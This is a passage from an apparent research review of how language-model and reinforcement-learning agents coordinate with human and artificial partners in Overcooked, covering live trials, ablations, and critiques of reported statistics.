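| The proxies themselves | Full archive | No set limit | 22.8 (23) | 20.9 (21) |
| Best response to a full-archive clone | Full archive | No set limit | 22.6 (23) | 18.8 (19) |

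In two-player games, R1 did far worse than off-belief learning. Its median score was zero, so it lost all three lives in at least half its games. When given the conventions, it still averaged 9.9, so the games it survived must have averaged about 20 points or more. R1 could evidently cooperate well with the proxies for a whole game, but it often made too many wrong plays.

Giving R1 a description of the conventions nearly doubled its two-player score. If R1 had already learned these conventions from published guides, it didn't make full use of them without a reminder. Knowing human conventions didn't guarantee a good score in this test, and it wasn't necessary for one either, since off-belief learning did best among the ranked agents without ever seeing a human convention.

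R1 ranked first with three players, but the ranking left out off-belief learning because the researchers had no trained three-player version. R1's 0.6-point lead over the improved clone could also be due to chance, since an average over 100 games can easily be off by a point when many games score zero. The conventions again made almost no difference.

The amount of human data mattered more. With three players, the best response to a clone trained on the released games scored 11.9, compared with 18.8 when the clone was trained on the full archive. With two players, the best response to the full-archive clone scored almost as high as the proxies.

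### A newer model and partners that adapt

R1 dates from early 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 using ProAgent's framework. In the paper's version of Overcooked, two cooks on separate sides of a kitchen have to make one dish per episode. Every recipe needs an ingredient from each side, so the cooks have to choose the same recipe without talking.

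Their test partners were reinforcement-learning agents that had learned to adjust to scripted specialists that each made only one recipe. NestRL, the researchers' own agent, had practised with adaptive partners of this type, but not with the test partners. Each agent played rounds of five episodes with the same partner, and GPT-6.1 received a written summary of the earlier episodes in the round. The table shows how often each pair delivered a dish.

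| Agent | Partners can make every recipe | Partners can make two of six recipes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 with ProAgent | 89% | 33% |
| NestRL | 82% | 77% |
| Five other learned agents, trained with specialists | 35–56% | 28–41% |
| The same five methods, trained with adaptive partners | 68–92% | Not tested |

When every partner could make every recipe, GPT-6.1 could choose one and let its partner follow. It did worse when it had to work out which recipes its partner could make. Its success rate rose from 16% in the first episode of a round to 46% in the fifth, so it learned about its partner, but slowly. NestRL had learned to pick up an ingredient and hold it while watching whether the partner reached for a matching one.

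NestRL had a considerable advantage here because it had practised with partners with the same three sets of abilities. The learned agents without such practice did about as badly as GPT-6.1. Practice with similar partners seems to explain these results better than the difference between language models and reinforcement learning does. The partners had never learned from human play, so the test measures how well an agent adapts and gives little evidence of what it knows about people.

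In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied how deeply an agent should reason about its partner. They used Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available language model, in a small symmetrical kitchen. An order-0 agent ignores what its partner might do. An order-1 agent predicts its partner's next action by assuming the partner is order 0, and an order-2 agent assumes the partner is order 1. The model chose one action at each time step, and the pair had 100 steps to deliver a soup.

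Two order-0 agents never completed the task, and two order-1 agents seldom did. Two agents of the same order tend to make the same choice, such as stepping into the same space or waiting for the other to go first. An order-0 agent paired with an order-1 agent needed only about 44 steps to finish. A language model's general knowledge of cooperation therefore did not stop two copies from getting in each other's way.

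Mu and colleagues therefore built an agent that works out its partner's order during play. It keeps a prediction for each order and starts by trusting all three equally. After each step, one version of the agent updates the weight $w_k$ of order $k$ by

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k\,e^{-\ell_k},$$

where $\ell_k$ is 1 if that order's prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. An order with two more mistakes than another therefore has only about 14% of its weight. The agent picks a prediction at random in proportion to these weights and chooses its own action accordingly. A simpler version always uses the order with the fewest mistakes so far.

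In pairings of different types of agent, including a population-trained one and a scripted planner, the two adaptive language-model agents averaged 48 and 49 steps. The population-trained agent also averaged 49, the planner 54, and the language-model agents with a fixed order between 56 and 65. So when the language model had to choose single moves, as the population-trained agent did, its best versions only matched that agent. The test used one small kitchen and one fairly old model, but the contrast with the large leads of ProAgent and Co-π-tree still needs explaining.

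### What else could produce the Overcooked lead

The language-model agents that outperform reinforcement-learning agents by a wide margin choose macro-actions, whereas the reinforcement-learning agents choose single moves. For a task that takes six moves, an agent with six possible actions per step has 46,656 possible sequences, only a few of which work well. Co-π-tree instead chooses one of six macro-actions. A well-trained reinforcement-learning agent doesn't search through these sequences during a game, but it can make a mistake at every step.

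Even a recent model does better with the simpler choice. Biswas and colleagues also had language models choose single moves, and the models often failed at tasks that one cook could do alone. ProAgent also depends on other hand-written code. Its success rate over 100 steps fell to 20% when Zhang and colleagues removed the routine that checks whether a command is possible.

Gessler and colleagues found that learned agents often fail with a new partner in situations they haven't practised. Path-planning code also helps here, because it works equally well from any tile, familiar or not. ProAgent's controller can also find another route when its partner blocks the way, even if the language model didn't anticipate the blockage. This is especially useful in the narrow loop of Counter Circuit.

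Co-π-tree also benefits from how the researchers describe the game. One of its inputs indicates whether any pot still needs onions, so a single rule covers both pots in Asymmetric Advantages, including the one that Carroll and colleagues' self-play agent ignored. Zhang and colleagues also found that a tree written for one kitchen usually kept much of its performance in another, whereas self-play agents transferred poorly. The tree transfers well partly because, unlike the self-play network, it doesn't receive the map. The executor handles the new layout instead.

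The prompts also contain advice about partners. In one of Co-π-tree's worked scenes, the soup is ready and the partner already has a dish. The advice is for the agent to fetch a dish too, in case the partner is slow or has other plans. An agent that follows this advice may seem to know something about people, but the researchers supplied that knowledge. The optional worked examples in ProAgent's prompt also include guesses about what both players will do.

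Finally, the simulator can keep both cooks still until a slow language model has chosen an action. This helps ProAgent, which Zhang and colleagues left out of their own live trial because of its delays. This wait doesn't explain Co-π-tree's lead, since the finished tree is fast.

### How to isolate the human-like prior

For a fair comparison, a reinforcement-learning agent would need the same six jobs, executor and description of the kitchen as Co-π-tree. It would learn which job to choose by practising with a varied set of artificial partners. Both agents would then be tested with the same new partners. If the language-model agent still did better, path planning couldn't be the reason.

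Even then, the advantage could come from knowledge of cooking rather than knowledge of how people act. Removing the language model's predictions about its partner is one way to check. Without them, Co-π-tree kept about two-thirds of its lead over COLE in Counter Circuit. Most of that lead evidently doesn't depend on explicit predictions, though the remaining rules may contain some implicit assumptions about partners.

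A better check would use two sorts of partner. Let $L$ be the language-model agent, $R$ the reinforcement-learning agent with the same jobs and executor, $h$ a group of people, and $m$ a group of artificial agents that never learned from human play. With $J$ again standing for the average score of a pair, compute

$$D = [J(L,h)-J(R,h)]-[J(L,m)-J(R,m)].$$

General cooking skill should help $L$ with both people and artificial partners, so it should largely cancel out. Knowledge of people should help more with people, which would make $D$ positive. The cancellation wouldn't be perfect. For example, random moves that break up standoffs may help more with rigid artificial partners than with people, who can step aside on their own.

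The ProAgent study allows a very rough version of this calculation, with clones in place of people. Across all kitchens and positions, ProAgent's average with learned partners was about 18% higher than COLE's. Zhang and colleagues reported that its average advantage over the best earlier method was more than 10% with clones. The comparisons weren't matched and the agents had different interfaces, but the figures provide no evidence that ProAgent's advantage was larger with the more human-like partners.

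## Live trials of reinforcement-learning agents

Only a live trial shows how well an agent plays with people, because tests with artificial partners measure how well it plays with other programs. Several teams have run live trials in Overcooked since Carroll and colleagues' study in 2019. Over time, they have trained agents with more varied partners, then with harder ones, and most recently in varied kitchens. None of these agents learned from human text, and most of the best ones were also trained without recordings of human play. Their scores are therefore the baseline that a language-model agent has to beat.

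### The usual design

Researchers recruit people through a website for paid studies, usually Prolific. Each person reads the instructions, practises in a tutorial, and then plays one game with each agent in random order. After each game, the person fills in a short questionnaire about that agent.

Because everyone plays with every agent, no agent can win just by getting the better players. Suppose that person $i$'s score with agent $j$, in the $k$-th game of the session, is

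$$Y_{ijk} = s_i + q_j + g_k + e_{ijk},$$

where $s_i$ is the person's skill, $q_j$ is what the agent contributes, $g_k$ is the gain from practice so far, and $e_{ijk}$ is everything else. When the same person plays with two agents, $s_i$ drops out of the difference between the scores. Each agent is equally likely to come early or late, so $g_k$ also drops out once the researchers average over many people.

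These effects may interact. For example, a skilled player may score far more with an agent that takes onions from the central counter but no more with one that ignores them. People may also carry habits over from one partner to the next. Randomizing the order of partners spreads the effect of these habits evenly across the agents but doesn't remove it.

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that people's scores rose over the session. About half of the players called themselves novices at Overcooked. Each agent in these trials plays with someone new to it, but by the sixth game that person has already played with five other agents. Because of this practice, the average score is a poor guide to how someone would do in their first game with an agent.

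Most games last about a minute, long enough to make a few soups. That leaves little time for the agent to learn about its partner or for the pair to settle into a routine.

Agents may also score well partly because they act faster than people. The game in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) runs at ten steps per second, but people typically take only three or four actions per second, so an agent that acts at every step can do much of the cooking alone. The researchers slowed their agents to human speed, but they note that this may have disrupted the agents' longer plans.

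### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play with 114 people in 2021. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each of five kitchens, and reported after every two games which partner they preferred. Participants earned ten cents for each soup, which gave them a reason to work around a bad partner instead of giving up.

People delivered significantly more soups with Fictitious Co-Play than with the self-play, population-trained or clone-trained agents (p < .001 in each comparison). They also preferred it to all three, although the evidence was weakest for the clone-trained agent (p = .047). A version that had practised only with fully trained partners did significantly worse, so practising with unskilled partners as well evidently helped.

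The recorded games suggest why. People stood still for much of the time, which self-play agents rarely see in training. The Fictitious Co-Play agent had trained with partners like that, because some of them were agents saved before they had learned anything. It moved about 35% of the time, more than the other agents, which suggests that people blocked it less often. In kitchens with two pots, it used both almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. An agent can therefore learn some habits that suit people without training on human data.

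The clone-trained agent may have been at a disadvantage because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that data for the training clone, whereas Carroll and colleagues had 12 to 17 games to divide. The trial shows that training with varied artificial partners can work better than training with one clone built from very little data. It is weaker evidence about how well an agent could do with a clone built from a good collection of human games.

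### Incompatible conventions and a human benchmark

Training partners may differ in ways that hardly matter, such as which route they take to the same pot. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore treat two conventions as different only if players who follow them score badly together. Their method, CoMeDi, finds a series of conventions one at a time. Each new policy $\pi_n$ learns to maximise

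$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n) - \alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*) + \beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the earlier policy that works best with it, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights. The first term rewards a high score with its own copies, and the second penalises a high score with the earlier policy.

Those two terms alone would encourage sabotage. For example, a cook could put a plate in an odd place and check whether its partner picks it up, as a copy of itself would. If the partner doesn't, the cook could stop working, which would lower the joint score and make the two conventions look different.

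The $J_M$ term discourages this trick. It measures the score in games where a random mixture of the old and new policies chooses the opening moves, and the new policy then plays with a copy of itself. A cook that stops working because of an odd opening loses points in these games. Once CoMeDi has eight conventions, a single agent learns to play well with itself and to imitate all of them.

Twenty-five people tested CoMeDi. In Coordination Ring, they averaged a score of 3.68 with CoMeDi, 2.48 with a version trained without the $J_M$ term, 2.24 with an agent whose training partners only had to choose different actions from one another, and 2.08 with a self-play agent.

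Sarkar and colleagues also report an average score of 3.25 for people who played with an expert human. Most trials compare agents only with one another, so they can't show how far the agents fall short of a human partner. In this trial, self-play reached 64% of the expert's score, while CoMeDi beat the expert by 13% (p = .045). The evidence for CoMeDi's advantage is weak because it comes from a small trial in one narrow kitchen. Still, the trial shows that an agent trained without human data can be about as useful as a skilled person in a simple kitchen.

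The researchers also estimated which of the eight conventions each person was following, based on the roughly half of game situations that pointed clearly to one convention. In those situations, 20 of the 25 people most often followed the convention that CoMeDi had found first, which is the one self-play produces. Yet the self-play agent did worst. No one followed a single convention all the time, and the agent probably failed more because it couldn't cope when people departed from a familiar convention than because it had learned one that was foreign to them. That fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that much of the failure in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations.

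### Generating more partners

Even a large group of training partners is a limited sample of how people might play. Liang and colleagues' method, GAMMA, learns from recorded games how to generate new partners. An encoder $q$ condenses each game $\tau$ into 16 numbers, $z$, which roughly describe a player's style. A decoder $p$ then uses $z$ and the game so far, $\tau_{<t}$, to predict the player's next action, $a_t$. Together they learn to maximise

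$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(\cdot \mid \tau)}\Big[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\Big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

The first part rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the styles close to a standard normal distribution, so that 16 numbers drawn at random from it usually produce a sensible player. For each training game, GAMMA draws a new $z$, and the decoder uses it to play as the partner. Some of these partners have styles that fall between those in the recorded games.

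The recorded games can come from artificial agents, people or both. To use both, Liang and colleagues first trained the model on games between artificial agents, then adjusted it using a small number of human games, and sampled new partners with styles close to the human average. They had 15 human games for Counter Circuit and 38 shorter ones for Multi-strategy Counter, a similar kitchen where cooks can make onion or tomato soup and the wrong ingredient can spoil a dish.

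They recruited 80 people to play one-minute games with nine agents in these two kitchens. The table shows average scores, rounded to whole points. The "original" agents trained directly with the partners in the first column, and the "generated" agents trained with new partners that GAMMA produced from those.

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, original | Counter Circuit, generated | Multi-strategy Counter, original | Multi-strategy Counter, generated |
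|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum entropy population (MEP) | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Recorded human games | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| MEP and recorded human games | Not tested | 91 | Not tested | 93 |

Generated partners helped in seven of the eight comparisons, and the gain was statistically significant in six. The gain was largest for Fictitious Co-Play, which went from just over one soup to almost three in Counter Circuit. But GAMMA couldn't make up for a poor set of original partners. CoMeDi's partners never learned to use tomatoes, so neither did the partners GAMMA generated from them.

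The best agent used recorded human play, but its lead was smaller than Liang and colleagues suggest. They put its lead over the strongest earlier methods at 60% in Counter Circuit and 43% in Multi-strategy Counter. Based on the average scores, the leads were about 20% over MEP and 9% over the clone-trained agent, and the 9% lead isn't statistically significant.

A more useful comparison is with the agent trained only on partners generated from MEP, which scored 81 in Counter Circuit and 88 in the other kitchen. Adding human games raised those scores to 91 and 93, so recorded human play seems to have added about half a soup in Counter Circuit and less in the other kitchen. Most of the improvement over the weaker agents came from better artificial partners.

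In the 2021 trial, Strouse and colleagues found that Fictitious Co-Play beat the clone-trained agent, but here the clone-trained agent scored at least twice as much in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues also built Fictitious Co-Play from 8 separate training runs instead of 32, trained the final agent for a tenth as many steps, and had more human games for Counter Circuit. In Strouse and colleagues' tests with a human proxy, reducing the runs from 32 to 8 lowered the average only from 10.6 deliveries to 9.1, so having fewer runs probably doesn't explain the reversal on its own.

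This matters for language-model agents too, because researchers often compare them with Fictitious Co-Play. In either kitchen of the GAMMA trial, an agent with twice Fictitious Co-Play's score would still have fallen well short of the best agent trained without human data.

### Choosing harder partners

GAMMA draws its training partners at random, so an agent may spend a lot of time with partners it already plays well with. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds an adversary, a small network that searches for difficult partners by choosing the 16 numbers that the decoder turns into a player.

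Simply looking for low scores would lead to useless partners. When the researchers tried it, the adversary kept choosing similar weak partners, including one that stood still in a corner. Their method, GOAT, looks instead for partners that do well with their own copies but badly with the learning agent. The adversary chooses a partner $\pi_P$ to maximise the regret,

$$J(\pi_P,\pi_P) - J(\pi_P,\pi_C),$$

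while the learning agent, $\pi_C$, tries to reduce it. A partner that scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the agent has a regret of 60, but a partner that never moves scores nothing with its copy and offers no regret to gain. The decoder stays fixed during this training, so the adversary can search through the styles it already knows but can't teach it to sabotage the game.

Forty people played with GOAT and five other agents in the same two kitchens as the GAMMA trial. In Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored significantly more than every other agent and beat the previous best by 38%. In Counter Circuit, it beat Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and the clone-trained agent, but its score didn't differ significantly from that of MEP or of GAMMA trained on MEP's partners.

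Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the leading agents were already close to the best possible score in Counter Circuit. The GAMMA trial gives some reason to doubt that, because the agent that also used human recordings scored 91 there, while MEP scored 76. Chaudhary and colleagues left that agent out of their trial, so it isn't clear whether harder artificial partners can replace the human recordings.

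The significance tests in both trials may overstate how certain the results are. Each team reports p-values below $10^{-100}$, which are hard to explain if each person played one game with each agent. Neither team states what it counted as a single observation. Either may have counted several measurements from one game as independent, which would make its p-values too small. The largest differences would probably remain significant under a stricter test, but some of the smaller ones might not.

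### Working out the partner's type

GAMMA and GOAT each train one agent to play with many partners, and the agent must learn how to adapt to them. TALENTS, the agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, explicitly estimates its partner's type and plays accordingly.

The researchers first trained 24 agents with different preferences, such as chopping ingredients or avoiding washing plates. They used an encoder and decoder like GAMMA's to summarise how these agents played, then grouped these summaries into types. During training, TALENTS was given its partner's type and learned a response to each type.

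With a new partner, the agent has to infer the type. It keeps a weight for each of the $K$ types and updates the weights after every action. Let $\ell_c$ be the negative logarithm of the probability that type $c$ gave to the partner's latest action, so a surprising action has a large $\ell_c$. The update is

$$\tilde{w}_c \propto w_c\, e^{-\eta \ell_c}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

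The left-hand step, which resembles the rule in Mu and colleagues' language-model agent, lowers the weight of types that predict badly. The right-hand step then shares part of the total weight equally among the types. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.4, so with four types no weight could fall below 10%. This lets the agent quickly revise its estimate of its partner's type when the partner changes strategy. When they replaced an artificial partner halfway through a game, TALENTS adjusted, but a version without the sharing step didn't and scored less from then on.

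The live trial had 119 participants, each assigned to one of three kitchens. The game was harder than standard Overcooked, with two recipes, time limits on orders and bonuses for fast deliveries. Each person played four-minute games with three agents: TALENTS, a GAMMA agent, and an agent trained directly with the original partners. The longer games gave the agents more time to adapt.

Teams with TALENTS scored significantly more than teams with either of the other agents, though the scores appear only in a chart. The researchers excluded games by inactive people, and the details of their test imply that about 86 people remained. The result therefore applies to people who kept playing, much like Carroll and colleagues' result after they removed uncooperative games.

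All three agents learned without human data. The GAMMA agent also learned from generated partners but scored lower, which suggests that identifying the type of partner helped beyond training with a wide range of them. The main result combines the three kitchens, so it may hide differences between them. With artificial partners in Forced Coordination, TALENTS had scored 57 points, compared with 79 for the agent trained directly with the original partners.

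These agents also chose high-level actions instead of single moves, so reinforcement learning can work with the kind of interface that most language-model agents in Overcooked use. This trial had no language-model agent to compare them with.

### Varying the kitchen

The most recent of these trials tested an agent that had never trained in the kitchen where it played with people. Zhang and colleagues call their method Cross-Environment Co-Play. They trained a set of self-play agents in thousands of randomly generated kitchens, with the onions, pots and serving counter in different places. They saved early, middle and late versions of each agent, much as in Fictitious Co-Play, and then trained a new agent with these partners in varied kitchens.

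The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later. This included the partner's position, so the agent couldn't predict well without some idea of what its partner would do. The network had a memory, so it could also use the partner's earlier actions.

Seventy-three people each played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in either the Coordination Ring or the Counter Circuit kitchen. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher than each of the other five agents in both kitchens. Those five were Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE (which is rewarded for identifying its partner), and a self-play agent trained across many kitchens.

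Four of the other agents had one advantage, because they had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. PACE may have been at a disadvantage, though, since a 200-step game leaves little time to identify a partner. The trial can't show which of the recent methods is best, because it didn't include GAMMA, GOAT or TALENTS and the scores appear only in a chart.

More varied partners probably don't explain the result. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the training partners' choices differed in the same situations. On average, their own partners differed about as much as those of Fictitious Co-Play and less than those of MEP and CoMeDi. The varied kitchens probably matter because they make an agent cope with many unfamiliar situations instead of memorising what usually happens in one kitchen. But varied kitchens weren't enough by themselves, since the self-play agent also trained in them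 and scored lower.

The prediction task may account for part of that difference. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, the agent did worse with artificial partners, but they didn't repeat that test with people. With the task, the agent predicted people's movements better than chance, although it had never seen a person play. Its predictions were more accurate in games where the pair scored more, but skilled players may simply be easier to predict.

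The agent also seems to have learned something about its partner's skill. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from the agent's internal state whether an artificial partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training. When they applied it to games with people, the players it classed as "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the match was loose. In Coordination Ring, the agent adapted to the skill of artificial partners. It tended to finish filling one pot itself if its partner was unskilled, but used the nearest pot if it could expect a skilled partner to help. So an agent can form some useful expectations about its partner from practice with other programs, and anyone proposing a language-model agent would need to show that human text gives it better ones.

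## Live trials of language-model agents

A language model's knowledge of people only helps a partner if the model acts in time. Live games of Overcooked usually run in real time, so play continues while the model generates its answer. Most live trials of language-model agents therefore test ways around this delay. They also mostly compare language-model agents with one another, not with reinforcement-learning agents.

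### What a slow answer costs

The clearest measurements come from the single-player tests that Zhang and colleagues ran before building DPT-Agent. The tests used a version of Counter Circuit in which the cook makes burgers to order. A burger earns 15, 20 or 25 points depending on its filling. The cook loses 10 points for each order that runs out of time and for each wrong burger served, and beef left in the pan too long starts a fire. The game advances four steps a second, so if a model takes 4.5 seconds to choose a command, the game has advanced 18 steps by the time it answers.

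Each of 28 language models played 20 games. The table compares some of them with the hand-written state machine, which responds without delay. Points per command exclude the penalties.

| Decision-maker | Seconds per decision | Points per command | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State machine | 0 | 5.59 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 2.00 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-14b | 1.59 | 2.29 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.78 | 1.43 | 24.5 |
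| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 6.51 | 1.39 | −5 |
| o3-mini | 5.10 | 0.94 | −20.5 |
| Llama3.2-3b | 0.64 | 0 | −40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70b | 6.69 | 0.38 | −42.5 |

GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V2.5 earned almost the same number of points per command, but GPT-4o-mini finished about 30 points ahead. Its cook was busy for 85% of the game, compared with 52% for DeepSeek-V2.5's. Llama3.2-3b responded fastest of these models but never delivered a burger. It scored −40, the penalty for four missed orders.

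Delay doesn't explain the whole gap, because the state machine also earned more than twice as many points per command as any language model. Delay may contribute indirectly to this difference, since a command that made sense a few seconds ago may be useless now. But the state machine's programmers also knew the recipes and could write good rules for them.

### How DPT-Agent keeps moving

DPT-Agent lets the state machine do the cooking and runs the language model in the background.

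1. By default, the state machine works on the order with the least time left.
2. Meanwhile, the model reads the recent history of the game and writes a short note on the partner's habits, such as which orders the partner tends to take.
3. In a separate request, the model looks at what has gained or lost points and writes guidelines for the agent's own play.
4. The model then uses the note and the guidelines to write a short list of urgent tasks in code, such as "prepare beef if fewer than three pieces are cooked or cooking". The state machine carries out each task once and goes back to its default.

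In one test game, the agent's partner was a script that only prepared beef. By step 78, DeepSeek-R1-70b had noted that the partner kept passing cooked beef across the counter, and it recommended that the agent handle the lettuce and bread.

With this design, slow reasoning hurt scores much less. In the single-player kitchen, where there is no partner to model, DeepSeek-R1-70b's score rose from −42.5 to 60 even though it now took nine seconds per answer. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32b, took 15 seconds per answer, or 60 game steps, and still scored 51.

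However, the state machine scored 65 without any model, and DPT-Agent scored lower with every model tested. It scored 21 with GPT-4o-mini, the model the researchers later used with people. So in this kitchen, the models' instructions tended to make the state machine perform worse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that DPT-Agent has trouble consistently beating the state machine.

They also tested 17 models with three scripted partners that should be easy to understand, since each did only one job: preparing beef, preparing lettuce, or assembling and serving burgers. DPT-Agent averaged 46.6 points with the module that infers the partner's intentions and 44.2 without it. The module raised the score for ten models and lowered it for seven.

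### DPT-Agent with people

For the live trial, the researchers recruited 71 university students and kept the data from 68, excluding those who didn't finish or who played passively. Thirty-six played in the kitchen based on Counter Circuit and 32 in the one based on Asymmetric Advantages. Each person played two games with each of four agents, in random order, and each game lasted about two minutes.

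All four agents used GPT-4o-mini and a state machine. Two were versions of DPT-Agent, one with the intention module and one without. The other two used common methods for language-model agents: ReAct, in which the model writes down its reasoning before it acts, and Reflexion, in which it also writes notes on its failures. The table gives average scores with standard errors.

| Agent | New Counter Circuit | New Asymmetric Advantages |
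|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 99.0 ± 9.9 | 115.0 ± 9.3 |
| Reflexion | 97.8 ± 7.2 | 119.7 ± 10.5 |
| DPT-Agent without the intention module | 103.2 ± 7.1 | 152.0 ± 8.1 |
| DPT-Agent | 111.5 ± 5.4 | 160.6 ± 8.0 |

The intention module comes closest to testing whether a language model's expectations about people help. It added 8.3 points in one kitchen and 8.6 in the other, less than the value of one beef burger. Whether that exceeds the noise depends on the standard error of the difference,

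$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho s_1 s_2},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard errors of the two averages and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores that the same people got with the two agents. If $\rho$ is zero, the standard errors of the difference are 8.9 and 11.4 points, so neither gain reaches even one standard error. Because everyone played with both agents, $\rho$ is probably above zero, but it would have to be about 0.8 or higher for either gain to reach two standard errors.

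The average gain across the kitchens is 8.5 points with $\rho$ at zero, and its 95% interval runs from about −6 to 23. Zhang and colleagues call the improvement significant but don't report a test of it. This trial can't show that the module helps, though it may well help a little.

The evidence for the rest of DPT-Agent is stronger, at least in one kitchen. In New Asymmetric Advantages, the complete agent scored 46 points more than ReAct, a difference of nearly four standard errors. In New Counter Circuit, it led by about 12 points, or roughly one standard error.

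The larger lead may come partly from using the model less. The paper's prompt for ReAct tells the model to assign enough tasks to keep the agent busy. DPT-Agent's prompt tells it to assign tasks only when a change is necessary, and otherwise to return an empty list. That is a good instruction, given how well the state machine did alone. DPT-Agent also completed more of the steps in the burgers that each pair served, about 60% compared with about 50% for ReAct.

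The trial's biggest omission is that it didn't test the state machine by itself, so its results don't show whether GPT-4o-mini made the agent a better or worse partner. The single-player result doesn't answer the question either, because with a real partner, a model might detect things that fixed rules miss.

### An earlier test in the same kitchen

Members of the same team had already studied the intention module with people. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 68 people played with an agent, again based on GPT-4o-mini, in the burger kitchen that DPT-Agent later used. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and intend, and it is mutual here because the person is also trying to understand the agent.

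The researchers combined four communication arrangements with two versions of the agent, one with an intention module and one without. Players who could send messages might say, for example, that they would make the next beef burger.

The module had no significant effect on the team's score, but people felt that the agent understood them better with it. Teams in which both sides could send messages scored lower, and most participants thought that talking to the agent added to their workload. In a game this fast, stopping to type or read leaves a person less time to cook.

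A trial with 68 people could easily fail to detect an effect of the size later seen with DPT-Agent, so the null result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But both trials used the same model in much the same game, and neither gives good evidence that guessing the partner's intentions raised the score.

### The Hierarchical Language Agent

*LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that combined a slow model with a faster component before DPT-Agent did. The system, first described in 2023, was designed mainly to follow a person's spoken or typed requests during a game of Overcooked.

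GPT-3.5 interprets the request, replies to the person and checks whether the agent has finished the job. A smaller model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, chooses macro-actions, and a script carries them out. If a person asks for two chopped onions and then says "one more", GPT-3.5 has to infer that this means another chopped onion.

The smaller model doesn't choose entirely by itself. The agent takes the available macro-action $a$ with the highest value of

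$$\log P_{\text{LM}}(a \mid s) + \alpha V(a \mid s),$$

where $P_{\text{LM}}$ is the probability that Llama 2 gives to the macro-action in situation $s$ and $V$ is a hand-coded estimate of how much it helps to complete orders. The weight $\alpha$ is small while a request is outstanding and larger once the agent has fulfilled it. When nobody is giving instructions, the agent therefore relies more on its programmers' judgment of what is useful.

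The researchers compared the full agent with versions that lacked one part. In preliminary tests, a version in which Llama 2 chose single moves often got stuck and missed every order, so the researchers left it out of the live trial. Sixty volunteers, 15 in each of four kitchens, played with the remaining three agents.

| Agent | Seconds to choose a macro-action | Ring | Partition | Bottleneck | Quick |
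|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and the script | 4.16 | 80.9 | 33.0 | 102.4 | 60.8 |
| Llama 2 and the script | 2.30 | 92.5 | 57.7 | 103.8 | 71.2 |
| Full agent | 1.07 | 114.4 | 100.3 | 130.3 | 117.2 |

The full agent led the Llama 2 version by 2.6 to 3.1 standard errors in each kitchen, assuming the scores are independent, so the lead is unlikely to be noise. More volunteers also preferred the full agent. In the scored games, its margin over the GPT-3.5 version reached 50 percentage points.

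Delay contributed to these results. Only 27% of the GPT-3.5 version's attempts to serve a dish were useful, compared with 100% for the full agent, and many commands had become impossible by the time the model gave them. But the low scores also reflect the loss of the hand-coded values, which the GPT-3.5 version lacked because the researchers couldn't obtain the probabilities that the formula needs.

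Liu and colleagues showed that a language model could take instructions from a person during a fast game. Training on human text helps the model understand requests such as "one more", which the reinforcement-learning agents in most Overcooked trials have no way to receive. Understanding requests is a different skill from anticipating what a silent partner will do.

### A larger effect of modelling the partner

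In *DPMT*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied that silent case in three of the same kitchens. Their agent also has a fast and a slow part. The slow part, usually GPT-4o, estimates what the partner knows about the game, what style of player they are and what they intend to do next. A smaller Llama model uses these estimates to choose macro-actions.

In one experiment, a person followed a fixed strategy for five games with each agent in each kitchen. The last column shows the Hierarchical Language Agent's results when it had no requests to follow.

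| Kitchen | DPMT | Without the partner model | Hierarchical Language Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 121 | 44 | 99 |
| Bottleneck | 101 | 23 | 60 |
| Quick | 104 | 9 | 87 |

The researchers then had 30 people play freely with the same agents, and the full agent again scored highest in every kitchen. Those scores appear only in a chart.

These effects are far larger than DPT-Agent's 8 points, but the stripped-down agent loses more than its knowledge of the partner. The partner model is the system's slow part, so removing it also removes GPT-4o's reasoning and leaves a small model to play alone. The Hierarchical Language Agent has no such partner model either, and it still scored far more than the stripped-down version.

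Li and colleagues got better evidence by removing one kind of estimate at a time. The score fell in every case, most noticeably in Quick without the estimate of intentions and in Bottleneck without the estimate of style. This suggests that the estimates were useful, but the partner in those tests followed a fixed strategy, which makes a person unusually easy to predict.

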